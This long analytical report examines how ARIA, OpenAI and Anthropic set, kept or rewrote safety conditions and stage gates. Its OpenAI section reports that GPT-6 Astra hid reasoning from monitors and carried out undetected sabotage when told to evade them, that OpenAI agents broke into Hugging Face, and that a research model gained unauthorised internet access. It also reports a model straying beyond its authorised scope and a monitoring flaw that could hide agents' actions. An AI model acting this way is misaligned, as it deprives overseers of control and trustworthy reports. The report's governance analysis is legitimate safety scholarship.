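In its strategy document, the team concedes to critics that undirected research may produce the most important discoveries, and that complete reverse-engineering might succeed with more time and money. Its members disagree about how much of this research to do. The team recommends only that the typical interpretability researcher move towards practical work, because it thinks too few people do such work.

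Whether that is good advice depends on what other researchers are doing. ARC is still pursuing complete explanations, and Anthropic has set a target date for an interpretability goal, so work on the ambitious approach continues. But the team admits it is hard to tell whether too many people are working on reverse-engineering, and if most researchers took its advice at once, there could soon be too few people doing that work.

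More results may not settle the disagreement. The team wants to judge ambitious reverse-engineering by whether it helps with practical tasks, as it judged SAEs. Anyone who agrees with Richard would expect even a successful programme to fail that test for years.

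## ARIA's Safeguarded AI: an £18 million award cancelled

Google DeepMind's interpretability team changed direction because its main method had performed worse than a simpler one. The Advanced Research and Invention Agency (ARIA), a British government funder, cancelled an £18 million award in 2025, before the main research had begun. It did so because the director in charge expected ordinary AI progress to produce much of what the award was meant to fund.

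The award was part of Safeguarded AI, a £59 million programme that aims to give AI systems mathematical guarantees of safety. The programme started in mid-2024 and should finish at the end of 2027. David Dalrymple, a software engineer known as "davidad", was its first director and wrote its founding plan, which ARIA calls a thesis.

### How a gatekeeper would work

Dalrymple (2024) argued in *Safeguarded AI* that the usual safety tests can reveal a problem but give little assurance when they find none. Testers try a limited number of prompts, and users can always try others or build the model into a larger system that nobody tested. He wanted guarantees that would cover every plausible starting condition, even if there were infinitely many.

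He proposed a "gatekeeper", a set of AI tools that lets another AI system act only within agreed limits. Suppose the operator of an electricity grid wants an AI system to balance supply and demand. AI assistants would help engineers write a mathematical model of the grid, and people would audit it. The engineers would then write a specification, such as a maximum probability that the system causes an injury that would not otherwise have happened. Advanced AI would train a controller for the grid and search for a proof that the controller meets the specification. A much simpler program would check the proof before anyone switched the controller on.

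Checking a proof is far easier than finding one, so nobody would have to trust the AI that found it. But the guarantee is only as good as the model of the grid. If the engineers left out cyberattacks, the proof would not cover them. Conjecture also wanted systems with predictable limits, but it relied on people following the system's reasoning rather than on proofs.

### Three demonstrations

Dalrymple split the programme into three parts, each meant to refute a claim that sceptics made about the approach.

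| Part | Sceptical claim | Promised demonstration |
|---|---|---|
| Scaffolding | Nobody can formally specify what it means for a system to be safe in the real world | A tool that lets experts who aren't mathematicians write models and specifications, with a proof checker for AI systems to use |
| Machine learning | Training an AI system that provably meets a specification would not be economically competitive | A trained controller for an important complex system, in simulation, with verified safety limits and better performance than uncertified ones |
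| Applications | Hardly anyone would use such systems even if they existed | An organization running one in actual production |

He wrote that success with any one of these would make the programme valuable, and that success with all three would show a workable path to safe transformative AI.

He also planned to release the money in stages. Theorists would get small grants first and could change problems quarterly or even monthly. Potential users would then get a little money to work out what they needed. One or two software companies would draw up requirements for the tools, and a much larger award would follow if that went well. Machine learning would have a short first phase before its main award.

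These are stage gates, but Dalrymple did not say what result would lead ARIA to stop any part of the programme. He came closest in a list of open questions, where he asked whether ARIA would attract strong enough participants for the machine-learning work.

### The numbers behind the theory of change

The thesis was more precise about the programme's largest ambition, to persuade rival AI developers and governments to use very powerful AI only inside systems with guarantees. Dalrymple thought they might agree if scientists came to believe that the approach would make superhuman AI safe to release in less than 15 years and, until then, would earn more than 5 percent of what unrestricted AI could.

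He supported this with a simple two-player game. A player who accepts the restriction earns only a fraction of AI's value for some years, then all of it. Dalrymple discounted future income by 5.33 percent a year. If the restriction lasts ten years and the player earns 16.9 percent of AI's value during that time, the player keeps about 66 percent of the total value. By the same arithmetic, a 30-year restriction at 3 percent would leave about 23 percent.

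Dalrymple put opinion in 2024 at 30 years and 3 percent, where neither player wants the restriction even if the other accepts it. He hoped a successful programme would move opinion to about 13 years and 6 percent, which would preserve about 54 percent of the value. In his model, each player would then do best to accept the restriction if the other did.

The positions on this chart seem to be Dalrymple's own estimates, but ARIA could have based an exit condition on them. It could have surveyed AI researchers in 2024 and again in 2026, and dropped the goal of international agreement if the typical answer was still above 15 years.

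### The £18 million competition

ARIA planned to give the machine-learning money to a single nonprofit based in Britain. Its *Safeguarded AI* (2025), the call for proposals that opened in April, offered up to five teams a total of £1 million to spend three and a half months preparing full proposals. This first phase was intended partly to reduce the risk of making the large award. ARIA warned that it "may choose to fund zero teams" if it did not become confident enough in any of them.

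ARIA's *Safeguarded AI* (2025), the second call, opened the main competition on 25 June to everyone, including teams that had received nothing in the first phase. Applicants had to write 30 to 50 pages, mostly about how they would run and govern the new organization, and show that if they won, other funders would contribute at least £3.6 million. The deadline was 1 October 2025, and work would begin in early 2026.

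### The decision to stop

ARIA's *AI progress and a Safeguarded AI pivot* (2025), an interview with Dalrymple from 28 November, describes how the competition ended. He said that every leading AI model released in the previous 12 months had been more capable than he expected. A run of four or five models had changed his mind, and measurements by the evaluator METR had also exceeded expectations.

METR's best-known measure is the time horizon, the length of task that a model completes half the time, measured by how long a skilled person needs. METR's *Time Horizon 1.1* (2026) reports a horizon of 60 minutes for Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which Anthropic released in February 2025, and 214 minutes for GPT-5, which OpenAI released that August. From 2019 to 2025, the horizon had doubled about every seven months, and at that rate it would have reached only about 100 minutes by August. METR later cut its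 recent values by up to 20 percent, which still leaves GPT-5 well ahead of the older trend.

Dalrymple's decision also depended on a judgement that progress would spread beyond software, which METR's measurements alone could not establish. The chart in his interview covered software research and development, whereas ARIA wanted AI that could model a power grid and prove things about its controller. He expected many of these abilities to "come online soon by default", so a dedicated team would add much less than he had thought in 2024. Other evidence was closer to ARIA's needs. For example, the Chinese company DeepSeek had published a model for formal mathematical proofs in April 2025, the month ARIA opened its first call.

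Shortly before the deadline, Dalrymple told ARIA's chief technology officer and Nora Ammann, the programme's technical specialist, that ARIA would more likely than not select nobody. The chief technology officer replied, "What if we just stop it right now?" Dalrymple said it had not occurred to him that ARIA could abandon the selection so late. Once he realized it could, he quickly agreed, and so did the chief executive when they called him.

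He didn't say when these conversations took place, but it was probably in September, about two months before the interview. By then most applicants must have done much of the work on their proposals.

### A gate that asked about the wrong thing

ARIA kept most of the money because it had split the funding into stages. It had set aside at most £1 million for the first phase, and it still had the £18 million when Dalrymple changed his mind. If ARIA had made the whole award in 2024, it would have had to either close a new organization or watch it do work that seemed increasingly unnecessary.

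However, ARIA had designed this gate to judge applicants. The June call listed four criteria: whether a team could do the research, whether its organization would be well governed, whether it was motivated and suitable, and whether Britain would benefit. None of them covered whether the research was still worth £18 million. Assessors could have followed the criteria and still funded an excellent team to do work that AI companies were about to make redundant.

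Both of ARIA's calls asked applicants to measure how well off-the-shelf tools performed on each technical objective, then to forecast how much progress over two years would come from their own work and how much from general improvements in AI. ARIA could have used these forecasts to set an exit condition by promising to cancel the award if general improvements were likely to deliver, say, three-quarters of the expected gain. Instead, it stopped the competition just before it would have received the forecasts.

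One can reasonably defend ARIA's decision not to wait for a review of the proposals. Applicants wanted the money, so they had an incentive to exaggerate how much they would add. Reading the proposals and interviewing the best teams would have taken until November or December, and Dalrymple already expected to reject them all. But the models that changed his mind came out throughout the year in which ARIA issued both calls. A scheduled review in June, before the main competition opened, might have spared applicants a summer of work.

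Someone who had not designed the programme suggested stopping. This fits the research on escalation, which gives some support to having someone else do the later review. Here the suggestion came up by chance in a conversation. Without it, Dalrymple might have completed a selection that he expected to end without a winner, simply because it was next on the schedule.

The cancellation was an unannounced-condition pivot, since ARIA had published no condition about the pace of AI progress. ARIA had warned that it might fund nobody, but that doesn't make the cancellation an honoured condition. ARIA stopped because it lacked confidence in the teams, and it did so before it could compare their final proposals.

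ARIA's *Safeguarded AI*, the programme's funding page in autumn 2026, warns that ARIA may make no awards in a given round, pause the call or close it early. Neither of the 2025 calls mentioned closing early.

### Where the money and people went

Ammann wrote in *Safeguarded AI*, the second version of the thesis, from May 2026, that the £18 million had gone towards the first part of the programme, now called "tooling". The tools were originally for physical systems such as power grids, but ARIA now wants large numbers of AI agents to use them to produce software, hardware designs and scientific models that come with proofs. ARIA had committed all the tooling money by May, but the thesis does not show how it divided the £18 million among theory, software and the other areas.

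ARIA changed the applications part next. According to the programme's main page, *Safeguarded AI*, ARIA decided in early 2026 to concentrate on cybersecurity and not to hold a planned second competition for physical applications. Existing projects could finish, including one on pharmaceutical supply chains whose team had interviewed more than 80 people in the industry. A few of the best might get extensions.

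Dalrymple then became a technical adviser, and Ammann replaced him as director. She had worked on the programme since before its launch, so her appointment gives little reason to suspect a break with his ideas. The page's team list does not include Yoshua Bengio, the AI researcher named as scientific director in the April 2025 call. ARIA had described him as supporting the machine-learning effort in particular, which may explain his absence.

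ARIA also got a new chief executive, Kathleen Fisher, who had led a programme at DARPA, the American defence research agency, that used formal proofs to protect software from attack. Her programme showed that verified components could withstand sustained attempts to break into real systems, including a helicopter. This experience may have made cybersecurity more attractive to ARIA. But Dalrymple was already proposing a verified firewall in November 2025, before she started the job. His own reasons were that results come faster in software than in physical infrastructure, and that AI was enabling more people to carry out sophisticated attacks.

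ARIA's calls for proposals show that it followed the new plan. In one that closed on 1 July 2026, ARIA sought teams to build and verify security-critical software and others to attack it. It opened another call on 4 September, with a first-round cut-off of 31 October. Funded teams will work in eight-week cycles, and a central partner will try to break what they build. It is too early to judge the results because ARIA will not notify the first applicants to this call until 30 November.

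"Technical Area 2" means machine learning in documents written before the pivot and applications in those written since. The autumn page marks the old area as cancelled, but the archived description below that notice still reads "we will award £18m".

### A reason that appeared later

Ammann gave two reasons for the new thesis. The first was the pace of AI progress, for which she linked to METR's time horizons and to an index of AI capabilities by the research group Epoch AI. The second was that timely international consensus on the gatekeeper had become less likely, so the programme would try to make society more resilient instead. She then referred readers to an earlier discussion of "these changes", the November 2025 interview, which doesn't mention international consensus.

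Ammann attributed the move of the £18 million only to the pace of progress, and used the loss of consensus to explain the new emphasis on resilience. Dalrymple covers that emphasis in the interview when talking about protecting power grids and water systems, so her link may have referred to the changes themselves and not to both of the reasons. Her wording supports this explanation, which is simpler than the suspicion that ARIA invented the second reason afterwards.

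In the notice about applications in early 2026, ARIA wrote that rapid progress had disproved the hypothesis that "high-risk dual-use AI might not be made openly available". A gatekeeper is most useful if dangerous models stay restricted and the public gets only verified products made with them, so an agreement to keep such models behind gatekeepers achieves much less once anyone can use them directly. ARIA may thus have gone from noticing faster progress in 2025 to doubting the whole plan for international agreement by May 2026.

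Outsiders can't confirm this, because ARIA may have had doubts earlier and kept them private. A government agency has diplomatic reasons not to announce that it has stopped expecting other countries to cooperate. But in November 2025 ARIA also wrote that its conviction in the programme's vision "remains unchanged", which would be a strange claim if it had already given up on a central part of it. The safest inference is that the loss of consensus explains ARIA's strategy in 2026 but is not evidence of why it cancelled the award in 2025.

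Ammann also didn't say what had made consensus less likely, and she didn't return to the two numbers Dalrymple had said would have to change, the years of research and the share of economic value. Readers can't tell whether scientists still doubted that the gatekeeper would work, or believed in it but expected governments and companies to race ahead anyway. The first would be a failure of the research, but the second could happen even if the research succeeded.

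### Is it still the same programme?

The programme can still be valuable by Dalrymple's standard, because ARIA is still pursuing the first of the three demonstrations and has made it more ambitious. It is also still pursuing the third, but in a different field. A verified firewall in daily use would show that people will adopt software with guarantees, but not that they will trust an AI system to run a power grid.

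No single organization now has the task of carrying out the second demonstration, which is to train a controller that both carries a guarantee and outperforms its rivals. Ammann's thesis includes research on how to verify neural networks that control physical systems, and ARIA may return to such applications as the tools improve. But ARIA is relying on AI companies to supply much of the missing ability, and nobody has promised to show that the combination is economically competitive.

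The programme has kept its original method but replaced the main route by which it was supposed to make AI safe. In 2024 the gatekeeper was meant to restrict what powerful AI could do, and eventually to be the only way anyone used it. The 2026 programme mainly helps people check what AI produces and defend themselves against attacks. The change in purpose is not complete, since Dalrymple had already written about strengthening civilization against rogue AI, and Ammann still hopes that working examples will change what experts think is possible. But a country can harden its software without limiting the AI systems that other people run.

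It also removes a safeguard. ARIA had wanted a nonprofit with strict governance and security to do the machine-learning work because the abilities it produced could also help people misuse AI. Dalrymple now hopes that AI companies will use ARIA's open-source tools to train their models in formal reasoning. ARIA no longer has a say in how the people developing these abilities are governed, although Dalrymple can fairly reply that the tools were always going to be open and that the companies were developing the abilities anyway.

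The new thesis has no exit condition either. Ammann lists questions that ARIA will keep under review, including whether it can assume that leading models will "remain reasonably steerable through 2030". That question could become an exit condition, since her approach depends on AI agents doing much of the work, but she does not say what evidence would answer it or what ARIA would do then. She also plans to keep updating what counts as an ambitious target. This is sensible when AI is changing fast, but it lets ARIA choose its standard for success after seeing the results. ARIA could limit that freedom by naming one system now, such as Dalrymple's firewall, and publishing whether it has survived independent attack and entered real use by the end of 2027.

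## OpenAI: a compute promise, a charter clause and a critical threshold

ARIA cancelled its £18 million award because of a judgement about AI progress that it had never written down as a condition. OpenAI, by contrast, published several commitments years before it might have to act on them. In 2018 it promised to help a careful rival that was close to building artificial general intelligence (AGI) before it did. In July 2023 it promised a fifth of its computing power to research on controlling superintelligent AI. That December it published a safety framework under which it would stop developing a model that reached a "Critical" level of danger, unless safeguards reduced the risk. In September 2026 it announced that a model, GPT-6 Astra, had reached that level.

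### A fifth of the compute

OpenAI formed its Superalignment team to work out within four years how to control AI systems much smarter than people. Ilya Sutskever, the company's chief scientist, and Jan Leike, its head of alignment, led the team. They wanted to build an AI that could do alignment research about as well as a person, then scale it up with vast amounts of computing power, according to the South China Morning Post. OpenAI promised the effort "20% of the compute we've secured to date" in *Introducing Superalignment* (5 July 2023). AIwire's *OpenAI Launches Alignment Initiative Aimed at Mitigating ‘Superintelligent’ AI* (2023) quotes Leike as saying that "20% of compute is not a small amount".

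OpenAI pledged resources to the team and set a four-year goal as a milestone, but it doesn't seem to have said what it would do if the team missed that goal.

The team lasted ten months, until Sutskever and Leike both left in May 2024 and OpenAI dissolved it. Fortune (2024) then reported, citing half a dozen people familiar with the team's work, that the team had never received the promised compute. These sources were anonymous, but Leike had written publicly as he left that his team had sometimes struggled for compute. He gave no figures, so his account only partly supports theirs.

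Nobody outside OpenAI could check the promise properly, because the company didn't publish how much compute it had secured by July 2023 or explain how it would count the 20 percent. Suppose its chips that month could do 100 units of work a year, and its total capacity then doubled every year. The promise could mean any of the following:

| Reading of "20%" | Units owed over four years | Share of OpenAI's compute in the fourth year |
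|---|---|---|
| A fifth of one year's work by the 2023 chips, spread over four years | 20 | 0.6% |
| A fifth of the work of the 2023 chips every year | 80 | 2.5% |
| A fifth of all compute, including chips bought later | 300 | 20% |

The words "secured to date" rule out the last reading, but many people probably understood the promise that way. The South China Morning Post wrote that OpenAI was dedicating a fifth of the compute "it has secured over the next four years".

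OpenAI also left unclear who would receive the compute. The announcement dedicated the 20 percent to solving the problem of superintelligence alignment, called the new team OpenAI's "chief basic research bet", and said that OpenAI expected many teams to contribute. OpenAI could therefore count compute that other teams used. It could also say that the four years run until July 2027 and that it always meant to use most of the compute late. Both defences fit the wording, but outsiders can't test either one because there seems to be no public total of the compute used, though one figure a year would have been enough.

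After dissolving the team, OpenAI moved the team's remaining researchers into other groups and put John Schulman, a co-founder of the company, in charge of alignment research. He left for Anthropic three months later. By August 2026, OpenAI was describing alignment as part of the training process itself. In *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026), the company said it now applied its main alignment techniques at more stages of training its most capable models.

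In the same post, OpenAI estimated that monitoring models for dangerous behaviour added roughly 20 percent to the cost of running those models. The estimate shows that OpenAI can publish a figure of this kind, but it doesn't fulfil the 2023 promise, because it is a share of a different total and covers supervision of current models rather than research on future ones.

OpenAI's compute promise was untestable as worded. Anyone who read the announcement's opening paragraph would have expected the Superalignment team to get a fifth of the compute, and there is fairly good evidence that the team received much less.

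### A promise to stop competing

OpenAI's 2018 Charter contains a much more drastic commitment. If a "value-aligned, safety-conscious project" came close to building AGI before OpenAI did, OpenAI would "stop competing with and start assisting this project". A typical trigger might be "a better-than-even chance of success in the next two years". OpenAI made this commitment because it was worried that the last stage of AGI development would become a race "without time for adequate safety precautions". The Charter defines AGI as highly autonomous systems that outperform humans at most economically valuable work.

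Few companies have promised to help a competitor win. The clause also includes a number, which most of the research organizations above have not published. But OpenAI said only that the number "might" be a typical trigger, and left the details to "case-by-case agreements". It named nobody to decide whether the condition had been met, and a rival that claimed to qualify couldn't make OpenAI agree. In practice, OpenAI's own executives or board would have to decide, and agreeing would mean giving up the company's main business.

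The example threshold is also hard to apply in a close race, which is when the clause would matter most. Suppose forecasters gave a careful rival a 60 percent chance of building AGI within two years and gave OpenAI 55 percent. The rival would have passed the threshold, but OpenAI could reply that the race was nearly even and that it might still finish first. OpenAI never specified how far ahead the rival had to be.

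OpenAI nevertheless used the clause as a reason to trust the company. *Planning for AGI and beyond* (2023) lists the clause among the parts of OpenAI's structure meant to give it an incentive to produce a good outcome.

At least one writer has argued that OpenAI should now act on the charter clause. FeedBagel's *OpenAI's Charter Commitment to Surrender AGI Race to Safety-Focused Competitors* summarizes an essay that names Anthropic as the qualifying project because of its safety-focused culture and its Constitutional AI method, which trains models to follow written principles. Applying the clause to Anthropic also requires showing that it will probably build AGI within two years and before OpenAI does. Nobody with authority at OpenAI appears to have said that any rival meets both conditions.

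In April 2026 OpenAI published a new set of principles. Euronews (2026) compared them with the Charter and concluded that OpenAI would no longer step aside for a safer project. It also quoted a blog post in which Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, compared AGI to a "ring of power" that makes people do crazy things. He proposed sharing the technology broadly so that nobody has the ring. This is a reason to reject the Charter's clause on stepping aside, since helping a single project win would concentrate control of the technology in that project.

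But OpenAI hadn't withdrawn the Charter. The copy on its website in June 2026 still contained the clause, so for at least two months only the older of the two documents included it. OpenAI doesn't seem to have explained which took priority.

OpenAI's later proposals suggest that it now prefers another solution to the same problem. In December 2026, Altman and Greg Brockman, OpenAI's president, called for shared safety standards that would let companies keep developing stronger models without putting more careful companies at a disadvantage. According to InfoCom's *Η OpenAI προτείνει όρια και δικλίδες ασφαλείας για την υπερνοημοσύνη* (2026), OpenAI argues that commercial competition gives users more choice and limits the concentration of power. In 2018, OpenAI had treated competition near AGI mainly as a danger.

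That change of mind is defensible, and common standards could slow a race without requiring anyone to judge which company deserves to win. OpenAI could either withdraw the clause openly or make it usable. For example, its board could ask an outside panel to estimate every six months each developer's chance of building AGI within two years. The board could also commit to opening talks if the estimate for a rival with adequate safeguards passed 50 percent and was 20 percentage points above OpenAI's.

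### What the Critical level required

In its first safety framework, the *Preparedness Framework (Beta)* (2023), OpenAI rated a model's risk from Low to Critical, both before and after safeguards. It would continue developing a model only if the risk with safeguards was High or lower. *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework*, a 2025 post on the forum LessWrong, points out that the first version also called for dependable evidence that a model at the Critical level wouldn't start Critical-risk tasks by itself.

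Under the actual rule, work could continue if good enough safeguards brought the Critical rating down. Some readers nevertheless understood the rule as a ban. In *OpenAI Preparedness Framework 2.0*, the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz summarized Critical as "do not train further, ideally roll back to previous checkpoint" (a checkpoint is a saved earlier copy of the model).

OpenAI replaced this version in April 2025. Under the *Preparedness Framework* (2025), a model reaches Critical in cybersecurity if, without human guidance, it can either find and exploit unknown flaws of every severity in many well-protected critical systems, or devise and carry out new kinds of attack on such targets when given only a broad goal.

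OpenAI would then "halt further development" until it had "specified safeguards and security controls standards that would meet a Critical standard". A separate section required safeguards that "sufficiently minimize" the risk during development, whether or not OpenAI planned to release the model.

The 2023 rule required OpenAI to reduce the risk before ending the halt, whereas the 2025 rule let it end the halt by writing a standard, though it still had to meet the separate requirement for safeguards. According to the LessWrong post, OpenAI had already failed to specify in 2025 what it would do at the Critical level. The post also argued that a promise to "sufficiently minimize" risk gave little guidance because it could apply to any level of danger.

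Even so, this came close to a full exit condition, with a trigger that experts could investigate and a real action. It also specified who would decide. The Safety Advisory Group, made up of OpenAI staff, would recommend what to do, the company's leaders would accept or reject the advice, and a board committee would oversee them. The threshold was a description rather than a score, and the advisory group could use its overall judgement.

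OpenAI also wrote that it expected to update the framework before any of its models became Critical. Thirteen months later, on 28 May 2026, with less than three months left to make the update, OpenAI (2026) still called the framework "the foundation" of how it managed the most serious risks.

### GPT-6 Astra reaches the threshold

In July 2026, OpenAI agents taking part in a cybersecurity test broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. Astra was in development at the time and was not involved, but OpenAI soon found that it might meet the Critical threshold.

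| Date in 2026 | What OpenAI did |
|---|---|
| 7 August | Announced that it could not rule out Critical cyber abilities, and paused work on Astra that did not meet new security controls |
| 18 August | Reported that some Astra training met the controls, while many other tasks remained paused |
| 28 August | Restarted a large training run that it had held back |
| 1 September | Designated Astra as Critical in cybersecurity and judged its safeguards sufficient for release |
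| 3 September | Released Astra, with its most advanced cyber abilities limited to selected testers at first |

OpenAI had good evidence for the designation. *Path to Astra* (2026) reports that the model got a perfect score on a test of turning known software flaws into working attacks. Astra might have seen some of those flaws in training, so OpenAI built another test from 20 more recent ones. Astra did far better on it than the previous model, GPT-5.6 Sol, and used two flaws that nobody had known about. Experts also had it attack a well-protected browser and operating system, and both attacks succeeded. The designation is more credible than ordinary advertising of a model's power because it also brought delays and restrictions.

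The evidence on safeguards is more mixed. In OpenAI's tests, Astra refused 91.5 percent of forbidden cyber requests disguised by jailbreaks, compared with 59 percent for Sol. Another test gave the models extremely hard or impossible tasks and a chance to cheat by attacking the surrounding systems. Sol tried to do so in 56 percent of runs, and Astra in none.

But OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) acknowledged that Astra was harder to monitor than Sol. Astra had more control over the written reasoning that OpenAI's monitors read, and included less incriminating information in it. When researchers instructed it to evade the monitors, it sometimes carried out sabotage undetected. OpenAI noted that these results came mostly from tests in which it had told the model to hide, and that Astra broke safety restrictions less often than Sol overall.

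Outsiders can't tell by how much these safeguards passed. Under the framework, OpenAI is supposed to choose a measure for each safeguard and a level that counts as effective. Its September announcement gave the scores without those levels, so 91.5 percent could have been well above the standard or just over it. The other protections might stop many of the requests that Astra did not refuse. Axios' *OpenAI to limit access to Astra's most powerful cyber tools* (2026) reported that OpenAI expected the safeguards to interrupt some legitimate work, which suggests it had set them cautiously.

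### A selective pause instead of a halt

OpenAI can argue that it kept to the framework. It designated Astra as Critical only on 1 September, after it had tightened its security and monitoring, so it never developed an officially Critical model without the safeguards it considered necessary. Its August announcement was a precaution, made the day after its experts concluded that they couldn't rule out the higher level.

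OpenAI chose the date of the designation, which weakens this argument. The danger depends on what a model can do, and Astra may already have been Critical on 7 August. If a halt starts only with the official designation, a company can keep training while it gathers evidence and announce the result once its safeguards are ready. OpenAI's rule allowed this, though the company may not have intended it.

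In August, OpenAI paused only the Astra work that fell short of its new controls, according to its *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026). Eleven days later, it wrote that over the preceding weeks it had "defined and started implementing" stronger security requirements for its research, and that some Astra training and evaluations already met them. If OpenAI was still defining a Critical standard during those weeks, its framework called for it to halt all development until it had finished.

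OpenAI also doesn't seem to have published a standard for safeguards at the Critical level. An appendix to the 2025 framework describes what safeguards at the High level might look like. For Astra, OpenAI described many measures, such as cutting research systems off from the internet and encrypting saved copies of the model, but didn't present them as a standard that the next Critical model would also have to meet.

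On the public record, OpenAI did not honour the halt as written but replaced it with a selective pause. It did respond to the trigger by slowing down, adding safeguards and restricting the release, all of which had downsides for the company. This judgement would be wrong if OpenAI had specified a Critical standard internally before 7 August, because the halt would then never have applied. OpenAI could settle the question by publishing the standard and its adoption date.

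The selective pause may have been a better policy than a complete halt, which could have stopped the training that made Astra more likely to respect restrictions. OpenAI also says it gave safety and alignment work priority when it moved tasks to the more secure systems. But these are reasons to have changed the rule beforehand, and OpenAI had almost 16 months to do so between publishing the halt requirement and announcing that Astra might trigger it.

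Instead, OpenAI began rewriting the framework when the condition was already close to applying. On 18 August, Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026) reported that the company was revising the document because its models were approaching or reaching the Critical levels. OpenAI had expected to update the framework before releasing Astra, but it didn't announce a finished revision by then. On 1 September it still used the 2025 definition of Critical and found that Astra met it, so it didn't rewrite the condition to escape it.

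Who was doing this work is also disputed. The *Financial Times* reported that OpenAI had disbanded its preparedness team in July, according to *OpenAI preparedness team* (Constantin, 2026). OpenAI said the team still existed. The framework gives the decisions to the advisory group and the company's leaders, so disbanding the team wouldn't violate it, but the advisory group would need someone to supply the evidence.

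### Pauses with and without a prior rule

OpenAI paused or delayed work several times in 2026. In August, *OpenAI Is Slowing Down Its AI Training* (Heath, 2026) reported that the company had also shifted resources towards safety. Much of the paused work was reinforcement learning, in which a model practises tasks and is rewarded for good results.

| What OpenAI paused or delayed | Its reason | Rule published beforehand |
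|---|---|---|
| Running frontier models in research systems with code or internet tools, July | The Hugging Face incident | None found |
| Reinforcement learning on its latest models intended for release, two weeks in the summer | The incident, Astra's possible Critical status and rapid progress | None that required this pause |
| Astra work below the new security standard, from 7 August | Astra's possible Critical status | The framework's Critical level, followed in part |
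| Its largest planned reinforcement learning run, until 28 August | Need for more evidence of alignment and safer training systems | The framework's call for extra safeguards on models forecast to become Critical |
| Reinforcement learning and internal use of frontier models, about 20 September to 1 October | A research model had gained limited internet access | None found |
| Release of GPT-6.1 Astra | More time needed to meet safety standards | Probably the framework's rule on safeguards before release |

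The last entry is uncertain because OpenAI hasn't explained the decision in terms of the framework. In September, Reuters relayed a *Wall Street Journal* report that the model had not reliably stayed within its authorized scope in internal tests. If the report is accurate, the delay is what should happen under the framework, which requires safeguards against a misaligned model as well as malicious users. *Managing frontier AI risk* (18 November 2026) gives GPT-6.1 Astra as an example of a model OpenAI was holding back until it met the company's safety standards.

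The pauses OpenAI made without a prior rule are still evidence that it will accept delays for safety. They are less useful for predicting what it will do next, because outsiders don't know how serious an incident must be to stop training or what must happen before training resumes.

The September pause shows the problem. During it, OpenAI had teams of AI agents try to break out of its research systems. The agents found previously unknown flaws, and the company fixed them and resumed training on 1 October, as The Straits Times' *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026) reported. The Tribune's *OpenAI resumes frontier AI model training after 11-day pause over security concerns* quotes OpenAI's finding that there was no route to the internet that agents could easily exploit while hiding from its monitors. That sounds like a sensible condition for restarting, but OpenAI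 published it three weeks after the restart.

On 22 October two outside groups, METR and Redwood Research, also reported several weaknesses they had found in a pilot review earlier in the year, including one that could have let agents hide hundreds of actions from monitoring. OpenAI told the reviewers it had patched every weakness affecting the safeguards on its products, but they said they hadn't verified the fixes.

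### New gates and outside assessors

OpenAI has since begun to turn its response into general rules. Its *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training*, published on 28 September, argued that developers should have to produce structured safety documentation before continuing any frontier reinforcement learning run. Ideally the documentation would become a safety case, the kind of evidence-based argument about risk that the aviation and nuclear industries use. OpenAI called this an aspiration and was still working on a framework to codify it.

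By November OpenAI had decided to train frontier models without live internet access. It had also divided development into research, internal use and external release, with a safety review before a model moves to the next stage. These stage gates apply earlier than the old framework's main release decision. However, OpenAI wrote only that the Safety Advisory Group "may" review its determinations, whereas the 2025 framework had made that group responsible for assessing whether safeguards were sufficient.

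The company has also given outsiders a larger role. ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms* reports that Apollo Research, METR, Transluce and Goodfire will have access to its internal models and systems. METR will examine alignment and monitoring in OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run. OpenAI linked the assessments to its commitments under a voluntary White House accord. The announcement came soon after California sued OpenAI over its safety incidents, making the unproven allegation that it put growth and rapid development ahead of safety.

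OpenAI says the pauses put it at a competitive disadvantage, and that it made these decisions without knowing whether other laboratories applied comparable standards. Its 2025 framework partly addressed this problem by allowing the company to relax its safeguards if a rival released an equally dangerous model without comparable protection. OpenAI would have to admit the change publicly, avoid meaningfully increasing the overall risk and remain more protective than the rival. It doesn't seem to have used this exception for Astra.

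The December proposal would extend such rules to the whole industry. A developer would have to show that it had adequate safeguards before its model crossed an agreed limit. For the first limit, OpenAI wants the test to focus on whether people can still monitor the model. Astra did worse than its predecessor in this respect. InfoCom notes that OpenAI did not specify how anyone would enforce the limits or what governments would do.

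OpenAI would set the limits partly by perplexity, a measure of how well a model predicts the next part of a text. This would give the rule a numerical limit, which the Critical level never had. But Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, acknowledges that perplexity scores are hard to compare between laboratories and miss improvements from techniques such as step-by-step reasoning. A model could therefore become much more dangerous without crossing a limit based on perplexity alone, so OpenAI would also use other tests.

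OpenAI has published its own models' scores, but it calculated them with internal code, so outsiders can't verify them. The four assessors' access can include saved copies of models, so an assessor could measure each new model on a text that OpenAI has never seen and publish the score before training continues.

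## Anthropic: a pledge to pause, rewritten

OpenAI left its halt requirement in place until a model reached the threshold, then paused only part of the work. Anthropic, which develops the Claude models, had also promised to stop under certain conditions, but it rewrote that promise in February 2026. By its own account, none of its models had yet reached the levels at which the promise would have been hardest to keep.

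### Three scenarios

The promise grew out of Anthropic's March 2023 strategy document, *Core views on AI safety*. Anthropic didn't know how hard it would be to make advanced AI safe, so it described three scenarios and its role in each.

| Scenario | How hard safety turns out to be | What Anthropic would do |
|---|---|---|
| Optimistic | Existing techniques are already largely sufficient | Speed up beneficial uses, and perhaps help policymakers with AI's wider effects on society |
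| Intermediate | Catastrophe is possible, but enough focused work can prevent it | Identify the risks, and find and spread safe ways to train powerful systems |
| Pessimistic | Nobody can control a system much more capable than people | Gather evidence that safety techniques fail, and "sound the alarm" so that others prevent the development of dangerous AI |

In the easier cases of the intermediate scenario, Anthropic thought it could make progress by improving methods such as Constitutional AI. In the harder cases, interpretability seemed its "best bet". If the situation was close to the pessimistic scenario, the response might be to concentrate on safety research while "halting AI progress in the meantime".

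The plan depends on Anthropic finding out which scenario it is in. It named one indicator, saying that the failure of its safety techniques would suggest the problem cannot be solved, but it didn't say how many failures would be enough, or over what period. It also warned that the worst scenarios might look like optimistic ones until someone builds a very powerful system.

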